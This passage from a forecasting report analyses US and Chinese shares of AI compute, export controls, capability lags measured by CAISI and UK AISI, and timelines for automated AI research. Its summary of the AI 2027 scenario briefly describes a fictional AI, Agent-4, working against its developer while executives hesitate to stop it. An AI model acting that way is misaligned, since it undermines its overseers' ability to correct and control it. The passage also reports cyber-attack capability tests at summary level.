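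The forecast gives China 15% of the gigawatts but a much smaller share of the computing power. If Chinese-held chips still do 40% as much computing per watt as everyone else's, China would have 6.6% of the world's H100e and the United States about 76%. China's share would be 9.6% if the ratio rose to 60%, and 3.4% if it fell to 20%.

A fall in China's share is quite possible. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its Blackwell chips. Epoch AI projects that as the Horinger data center in China expands, its computing power per megawatt will drop to the equivalent of about 400 Nvidia H100 chips by early 2028.

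Dean's forecast for AI 2027 had China's share of world compute holding steady at about 12% through 2027. He expected the share held by the four largest Chinese companies to slip from 9% to 8%, with smuggling and weakly enforced export controls keeping the national total higher. China had about 9% at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. To reach Dean's 12%, Chinese companies would have to have rented about another 600,000 H100 equivalents abroad, which is plausible.

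IDC projects a much lower figure for China, 2,782 exaFLOP/s by 2028, or about 2.8 million H100e. The world's stock would reach 60 million H100e at the end of 2026 if it tripled again. Even if it then stopped growing, China's projected 2028 stock would be less than 5% of the total.

### Chinese chip production

China's share will depend heavily on how many chips it can make for itself. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number. Huawei's chips are far less powerful than Nvidia's, so their combined computing power equals that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia's output. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and no more than 6% at the upper end of the estimate's range. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures the Hudson Institute cites, puts Huawei's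 output lower, at 1% to 2% of American production.

Huawei could not make the 1.5 million chips with Chinese parts alone, mainly because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. About 430,000 of the chips use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch AI expects the stockpiled foreign memory to run out in 2026.

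If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about a million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in memory supply and in computing power per gigabyte of memory. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory falls to 11 times as Chinese memory makers expand, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so its output is still about 100 times as large.

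The second factor is growing largely because of lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, has to make repeated passes with older equipment, which is slow and expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements for the restricted machines until after 2030. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for the United States to close loopholes in the controls on older machines and their maintenance. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in stricter controls.

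On these figures, China's share seems unlikely to rise in the near term. Chinese companies owned just over a million H100e at the end of 2025. Adding Huawei's 2026 output gives about 1.9 million, or 3% of a world stock of 60 million. Smuggling, imports and smaller Chinese chip designers would add to this total, but they would have to add more than a million H100e to keep the share at 5%.

China would need a much larger expansion to reach the 15% share in *Europe 2031*. At Horinger's efficiency, 56 GW of Chinese data centres would hold about 26 million H100e, though the number would be somewhat lower if the gigawatts include cooling and higher with more efficient chips. Huawei could not supply that many by making a million H100e a year. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China makes enough memory by the end of 2030 for Huawei to produce 12 to 18 million H100e that year, and two years at that rate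 would be enough. The forecast depends on Chinese memory production going very well at the end of the decade, or on large imports.

### The case that China is underestimated

Forecasters have tended to give Chinese chip production little attention. Dean models chip supply from TSMC and the Korean and American memory makers, but deals with SMIC mainly by assuming that it stays years behind. China's stock of compute is also unusually hard to observe, and Huawei kept up its production in 2025 using parts that export controls should have blocked.

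Measuring in H100e may also understate what Huawei's chips can do, because running a large model often depends less on arithmetic than on how fast a chip can read its memory. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output using Chinese memory would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, compared with 1% in H100e. If Huawei's best chip of 2026 sells for $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300, it would offer the same bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

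Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and the company plans to ship systems that link 8,192. Chinese developers who cannot buy better hardware have a strong incentive to help Huawei improve its software.

Epoch AI accepts much of this but still expects a wide gap between the two countries. Linking chips helps a developer use its computing power but does not give it more chips. In the largest systems, distant chips share connections that can become congested, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well they work. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete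 a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. To threaten the American majority by 2031, an error in the forecasts would have to be far larger than any critics have identified. The balance after 2030 is less certain, because China may by then have its own advanced lithography machines and it has fewer difficulties with electricity than the United States.

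### Export controls and H200 sales

Imports could raise China's share faster than domestic production, but both governments have limited them. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a model two generations behind its best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the conditions that followed in January 2026, including a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half the quantity sold to American customers.

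In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but that they had held back after guidance from Beijing. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

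An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so those chips would increase the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 by more than half. They would still be only 1% of a world stock of 60 million H100e. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers exports of three million H200s to China in 2026, which would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those exports would have more than doubled China's share, to about 8%, but the United States would still have held a majority.

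Rented compute may now matter more than H200 sales. On 16 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Large foreign data centres that want Nvidia's chips must certify that they do not serve Chinese customers, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. The president of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported.

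The investment bank Jefferies forecast the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, which suggests Chinese demand for rented chips was large. Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips instead. If many of those customers are American, strict enforcement would raise the US share and lower China's. Weak enforcement would restore the conditions Dean assumed for his 12% figure.

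### Construction in the Gulf and Europe

The share of computing power located in the United States could fall without any gain for China if companies built more of their data centres elsewhere. Companies build where they can get electricity soonest. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the returns on a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that each year of delay costs an American project about $550 million, more than a doubling of its electricity price would. A typical large project takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. With an extra year of delay, the United States would fall from second to fifth in the ranking of returns, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

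War has made the Gulf less attractive for data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short conflict with Iran would leave returns in the Emirates just below those in the United States, while a long one would drop the Emirates to sixth place. Iran has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in the Emirates.

Even rapid construction abroad would probably not end the American majority by 2031. In the *Europe 2031* forecast, the rest of the world has about 115 GW of the 370 GW total and would need another 70 GW to reach half. The gigawatt-scale projects announced in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total 24 GW. *Europe 2031* estimates that tripling Europe's share to 15% would lower the American share by about 9 percentage points, to around 60%. American companies would own some of the new foreign data centres, so the share they own would fall by less.

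### A conflict over Taiwan

A war or blockade that stopped TSMC's exports would cut off most new American AI chips, but it would not immediately change who held the existing ones. If supply stopped when the world had 60 million H100e and the United States still held its present share, it would have about 43 million. China would need decades to match that if it added a million H100e a year, and about three years even at the rate in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030.

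Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors. But Chinese chipmakers have had to learn to work without TSMC, which would help China more the longer a conflict over Taiwan lasted, as American chips aged and failed. China could gain more quickly if it captured TSMC's factories in working order, though it would then have to run them without foreign parts and maintenance.

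## The size of the capability lead between developers and between countries

The United States has at least seven times as much AI compute as China, but most estimates put the best American models only four to eight months ahead. The leading American developers are within about two months of one another on a broad measure of capability. Rivals have so far caught up with every leading developer, so no company or country is near a lead that others couldn't close.

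### How to measure a lead in months

Evaluators usually measure a lead by testing the follower's new model, finding the leader's earlier model that did equally well, and counting the months between the two release dates. If a Chinese model released in June matches an American model released the previous December, China is six months behind.

Another method divides the gap in scores by the speed at which the best score rises. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 points a year before that. At 15 points a year, a gap of 2 points equals a lead of 1.6 months. The same gap would equal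 1.7 months at 14 points a year and three months at the old pace.

Measuring a lead by the gap in scores and by the lag in time can give different results. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. The average gap was 8 points, equal to more than six months of average progress, but the average lag was only four months. One reason may be that the best score rises in jumps. Suppose a new closed model raises the record from 150 to 158, and four months later an open-weight model reaches 151. The gap is then 7 points, or more than five months of average progress, even though closed models passed 151 only four months earlier.

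Both methods normally compare public models, but a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If the leader holds its models back for *h* months and the follower for *k* months, the true lag is the public lag plus *h* − *k*. For example, if the leader waits three months before each release and the follower waits one, a public lag of six months means a true lag of eight months.

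Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released only to selected partners in April 2026, is a rare case in which outsiders could test a model that the public could not use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, compared it with other models, with the American models' safeguards switched off. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released to the public at the end of May, scored 38%.

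On other tests, Mythos Preview had little or no advantage over GPT-5.5. It scored 80% against 78% on a software engineering test, and 66% against 71% on a second set of cyber challenges. Public models therefore reflected the frontier accurately in only some subjects that spring.

### Leads between developers

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee counted 17 changes in the top position between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the middle of 2026. In that period, the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was about three months.

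Lee counted changes in the leading model, so some of the 17 may be a company replacing its own model. A company that did this every two months could hold a long lead even though each model led only briefly. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts only 12 changes between developers since GPT-4 came out, though its chart is undated. Even 12 changes mean that a different developer took the lead every few months.

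The most recent ECI scores are close. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. This put OpenAI less than two months ahead of Anthropic. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164, which put Anthropic a little over two months ahead in the skill most useful for automating AI research.

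By late November Anthropic also led another general index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points, the highest of any public model.

A small but steady difference in speed could still produce a long lead. If a rival improves at a fraction *f* of the leader's pace, it falls another 1 − *f* months behind every month. A two-month lead in September 2026 would grow to a year by the end of 2030 if the closest rival improved at about 80% of the leader's pace throughout. The leader would have to stay that much faster than every rival for more than four years. The lead has changed hands too often since GPT-4 for any developer to have had such an advantage.

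### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models limit how long a leader can keep a capability to itself. Once a model's parameters are public, the leader cannot cut off its rivals' access or switch the model off. A government or company needs only hardware to run it.

Epoch AI's four-month figure is the average lag since January 2026. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI put the lag at three months and 7 points. The change is too small to show that the gap is widening. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than others do, which would make the true lag longer than the one measured by the index.

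The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar lag in cyber attacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks of its own, such as finding flaws in websites and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

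GLM-5.2 looked weaker in a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks and because a model with the necessary cyber skills may still stall if it loses track of a long task.

UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so their real lag may be slightly shorter. But GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had measured. That result doesn't show how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

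The two institutes tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July, in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also asked it to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never became able to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

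The institutes did not convert Kimi K3's results into a lag in months. In October, Epoch AI put the next leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on a separate index of cyber benchmarks. That estimate is at the top of UK AISI's range from July, but the tests differ too much for the comparison to show a trend.

### Estimates of China's lag

The leading open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so Epoch AI's four-month figure for the open-weight lag is also a rough estimate of China's lag. The estimate is imperfect because some Chinese developers now keep their best models closed.

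CAISI (2026) measures the gap between the countries directly and finds a longer one. It tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April, on nine benchmarks in five subjects and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI assumes that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each subject equal weight.

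CAISI puts each model's ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different tests. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and was level with GPT-5.5 or a few points behind. On an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen, and CAISI chose its benchmarks before it knew the results. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also runs the export controls, but the British cyber tests point to a similar lag.

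When CAISI tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, it found that the model matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks alone, the lag was four months. In May, Anthropic had estimated that Chinese models lagged by "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain.

| Model and release date | Estimated lag | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Leading open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months on average | ECI |
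| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | US government tests in five subjects |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2 months | DeepSeek's own selection |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | US government general tests |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK government cyber tests |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Cyber version of the ECI |

News reports have varied much more. After Kimi K3 came out, Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. The newsletter writer scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the American models it appeared to match were only 7 to 49 days older, and warned against taking those benchmark results at face value. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The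 Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Reports in the autumn again differed on how far China trailed the United States. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, found that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind the best American one on LiveBench, a set of regularly updated questions. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year, according to the Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, and suggested that China's lag might grow to nine months.

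Neither figure converts directly into months. Models of quite different ability can get similar scores near the top of a benchmark, so a 3% gap may correspond to a long lag. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its index, adding some tests on which Chinese models do badly. Estimates that match a model with earlier models on unpublished tests are more reliable, and they have stayed between four and eight months.

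According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a developer six months behind would have models that complete tasks about a third as long as the leader's.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May paper describes two scenarios for the competition in 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so China has nothing comparable to that year's newest American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling cheap systems abroad. Anthropic gives neither scenario a probability.

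Anthropic expects policy to decide between them, and it asks the US government for three things:

- to close the gaps in its export controls, including smuggling and the use of foreign data centres;
- to make it clear in law that copying the abilities of American models through mass querying is illegal, and to help developers share information about it;
- to promote American AI systems abroad, so that Chinese companies have fewer customers.

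The government has since acted on part of the list, most notably with the November rule on foreign data centres.

The two ends of the 12-to-24-month range imply very different rates of Chinese progress. Suppose the lag was eight months in May 2026, as CAISI estimated, and American models kept improving at a steady rate. For the lag to reach 12 months two years later, Chinese models would have to improve at about five sixths of the American pace, and for it to reach 24 months, at a third of that pace. Tighter limits on chips could plausibly slow Chinese progress enough to produce a 12-month lag, but a 24-month lag would require it to slow drastically. If task lengths kept doubling every four months, American models could complete tasks eight times as long as Chinese ones with a 12-month lead and 64 times as long with a 24-month lead.

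Even the longer lead would not put one actor in control. In Anthropic's first scenario, a small number of American companies are at the frontier, so each still has close rivals. The lead would belong to a single actor only if one company pulled away from the others or the US government took control of them all.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in more than chip controls, since the other policies would protect its models from cheaper imitations and bring it more foreign customers. This is a reason to give more weight to CAISI's and UK AISI's measurements than to Anthropic's account of what causes the gap, though it does not make Anthropic's forecast wrong.

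Robert Lea, who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence report, doubts that limits on chips have worked well. He credits China's gains to growing expertise and to researchers' skill at adapting their models to Chinese hardware. Anthropic's response to this kind of argument is that better methods have not made up for China's shortage of compute, and that finding them also takes compute, because it requires many experiments.

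In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the GovAI researcher Zilan Qian criticises an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have time to slow down and make AI safe. Qian objects that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. She writes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet American fears of losing have persisted, so the call to get further ahead first could become a permanent argument against regulation. The dispute affects the forecast because the American lead would shrink if developers used it to slow down.

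### Why leads may stay short

The quickest way for a follower to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a huge number of questions. The follower does not have to repeat the research behind those answers. Anthropic says that Chinese developers do this to American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The Korea Times reports that the FBI and two other US security agencies made a similar accusation on 8 September 2026. Several leading Chinese developers deny it.

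Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it, and it doesn't work on a model that the leader keeps to itself. It may also transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on cyber attacks. This would make sense if public American models refuse many requests for help with cyber attacks, since refusals give a copier little to learn from.

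Someone who stole a model's weights, the parameters that hold everything it has learned, could run an exact copy given enough chips, even if the developer had withheld the model from release. That would immediately eliminate a lag of any length. To keep up with the model's successors, though, the thief would have to steal again or have the researchers and compute to improve the copy.

Staff who change jobs take knowledge with them, mostly from one American company to another. Meta, which was trying to catch up in late 2025, offered top researchers enormous pay packages, according to Epoch AI. By September 2026, new models from Meta and other developers had pushed Kimi K3 down the rankings. Movement to China is much rarer. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Leading Chinese developers pay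 about an eighth as much as American ones.

Published methods and shared data also keep developers close in capability. All of them can use the transformer, the published design behind today's language models. Qian notes that Chinese and American developers train their models on largely the same internet text.

Investors have been willing to fund developers that are trying to catch up. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI in 2025, but its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, which helped it raise money and rent more chips. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI reports that the company's market value was $65 billion in July 2026, more than 600 times as much. Chinese developers may need investors' support for years, as Lea thinks a price war could keep the industry unprofitable until 2030.

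### Why leads may lengthen

Several of these ways of catching up are getting harder. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. American developers also increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for copying a model, and this is reportedly causing DeepSeek difficulty. If developers withhold their best models for longer, followers will have only weaker ones to copy.

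Less of what makes a model good is now public. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then improve it with specialised data and practice tasks, a stage called post-training. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Internet text is open to everyone, but a developer can keep its practice tasks secret. Qian says the Chinese industry that supplies post-training data is at a very early stage.

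Compute may matter more as these other routes close, and Anthropic expects the effect of compute to grow as AI models do more of the research. Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models because it has lost access to advanced chips.

The record so far gives this argument only weak support. Chinese developers have stayed less than a year behind despite their country's small share of the world's AI compute. Google DeepMind used more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI judged in May that Google DeepMind was behind Anthropic and OpenAI at coding tasks that a model carries out on its own. Anthropic used about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI but was ahead in software engineering by September. If compute alone decided the order, these gaps would look very different. Distillation and rented chips may have hidden the effect of compute in China's case, but they do not explain the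 order among American developers.

### What would settle the question

The restrictions of late 2026 will test both explanations of China's small lag. If Chinese developers have kept up mainly through distillation and rented American chips, their lag should grow past nine months during 2027 and approach a year by 2028. If it stays between four and eight months despite strict enforcement, then talent, shared methods and Chinese hardware must matter more than Anthropic believes, and its 12-to-24-month scenario becomes unlikely.

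If open-weight models keep to the 4-to-7-month lag that UK AISI has measured, one would match Mythos Preview's cyber abilities between August and November 2026. If none has done so by April 2027, the lag in cyber abilities will have passed a year for the first time in UK AISI's measurements.

To show a large lead over other developers, a single company would have to stay ahead through several rounds of its rivals' releases, in software engineering as well as on general indexes. Six months at the top would be twice as long as any model has led since GPT-4. Tests of unreleased models would be better evidence. If evaluators kept finding that one developer's internal models were a year ahead of its competitors' best models, released or unreleased, the close scores of public models would no longer be reassuring.

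## Fully automated AI research held by one developer

No developer has fully automated AI research. In October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or more earlier, largely because AI was helping its researchers, but people still ran the work. The AI Futures Project now expects that an AI system will be able to do all of the research in 2027, while broader panels of experts expect comparable abilities to be decades away. Rivals would probably be only weeks or months behind the first developer to build such a system, though a lead of a few months could matter much more then than it does now.

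### Milestones before full automation

Forecasts of automated AI research refer to several different milestones. One is an AI research assistant that speeds up the work while people still choose the questions and judge the results. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached this milestone with an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

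The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI system so useful that the leading developer would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. People would still direct the research, using what forecasters call research taste, a sense of which questions to study and which experiments are worth running.

A superhuman AI researcher also has research taste. It can do all the mental work of AI research as well as the best human researchers, but faster, and cheaply enough for its developer to run many copies. This is the milestone closest to fully automated AI research. Some forecasts concern a still more capable system that would match top human experts at virtually every mental task, but a developer wouldn't need that to pass the threshold.

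The first developer to build a superhuman AI researcher could have the only one for anywhere from a week to several years. Published forecasts mostly give dates for the first such system, so a forecaster has to combine them with evidence about how closely rivals follow.

### One developer pulls away in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 with Dean's compute forecast, gives the fullest account of one developer extending its lead. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals start 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, because each improvement helps it make the next one.

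The scenario measures this effect with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress in the scenario, and growth in compute, which AI does not speed up, accounts for the rest. A multiplier of *m* therefore makes total progress about (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast as normal, so a multiplier of 10 makes it about 5.5 times as fast.

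| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's most advanced AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a coding assistant | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies doing most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| November 2027 | An AI vastly better at research than any human | 250 |
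| December 2027 | An AI much better than any human at every mental task | 2,000 |

In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain sells its model Agent-1 but keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly because Agent-2 is dangerous and partly to concentrate on research. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February 2027. OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to find better training methods, and in March it produces Agent-3. It then runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

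With coding automated, OpenBrain can quickly build practice tasks that teach Agent-3 the skills it lacks. Thousands of copies of Agent-3 work together on research problems and get higher scores for more impressive results. By June, most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully, but the best researchers still can, and research would go at half the speed without people. By September, hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 are running, each better at AI research than any human.

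American rivals fall further behind during these months. In July they release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. The closest rival is DeepCent, China's leading developer, which is only two months behind because of the theft. Its AI gives it a multiplier of 10 in August, when OpenBrain's is 25. DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's compute.

OpenBrain therefore leads other American companies by a wide margin but would not be alone for long. Its safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and executives hesitate to stop using it because DeepCent is so close behind. The government joins a committee that oversees OpenBrain, and the story then splits into two endings.

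In the hopeful ending of AI 2027, a group controls AI instead of one company. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's writers, describes a few dozen technology executives and members of the US executive branch who hold most of the power but are too divided to rule as outright dictators. Such a divided group would not clearly count as a single actor.

When the scenario came out, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI this capable, though their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times more slowly or more quickly than in the story. Astral Codex Ten suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, with about a four-in-five chance that progress will be slower. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last point at which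 the scenario is close to a robust prediction. OpenBrain has automated coding by then, but not research, so the later part, in which it pulls ahead, is more speculative.

### The scenario's record so far

In early 2026 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project, 2026). In mid-2025 the best AI model scored 74.5% on a standard set of software tasks, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

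AI 2027's largest error on sole possession was the starting lead. It put the top American companies 3 to 9 months apart at the end of 2025, but they were 0 to 2 months apart. A two-month lead gives OpenBrain much less time before its American rivals automate their research too, so the forecast that it will be the only American company to have done so depends partly on an assumption that has proved wrong.

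By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's prediction that Chinese models would be six months behind was about right, but China had not merged its leading AI projects as predicted.

In the scenario, AI nearly doubles the speed of algorithmic research by the end of 2026. In November, after outside evaluators reported on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project judged that the real acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. This is compatible with the slower overall pace measured in August, because the August measurement also covered revenue, compute and other predictions.

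### Dated forecasts and what they mean by automation

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the November update in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In that update, all of the project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland's median for that milestone had been around 2030.

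*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brings together researchers from universities and the main AI developers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. It gives tentative extrapolations of when AI could automate long research projects. Clark had given his own odds in May, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI has a target date. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of forecasters with strong records.

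| Source | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
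| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Automation of research projects that take months | Mid-2028, if tentative extrapolations hold |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for the forecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

The last forecast is so much later partly because it is for a much harder milestone. An AI system could do all AI research and still be worse than most lawyers or teachers. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress, so its dates should be earlier than those of forecasters who allow for laws and pauses. These differences don't explain the whole gap, because the project gives a substantial chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, roughly two decades before the panel's median for something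 similar.

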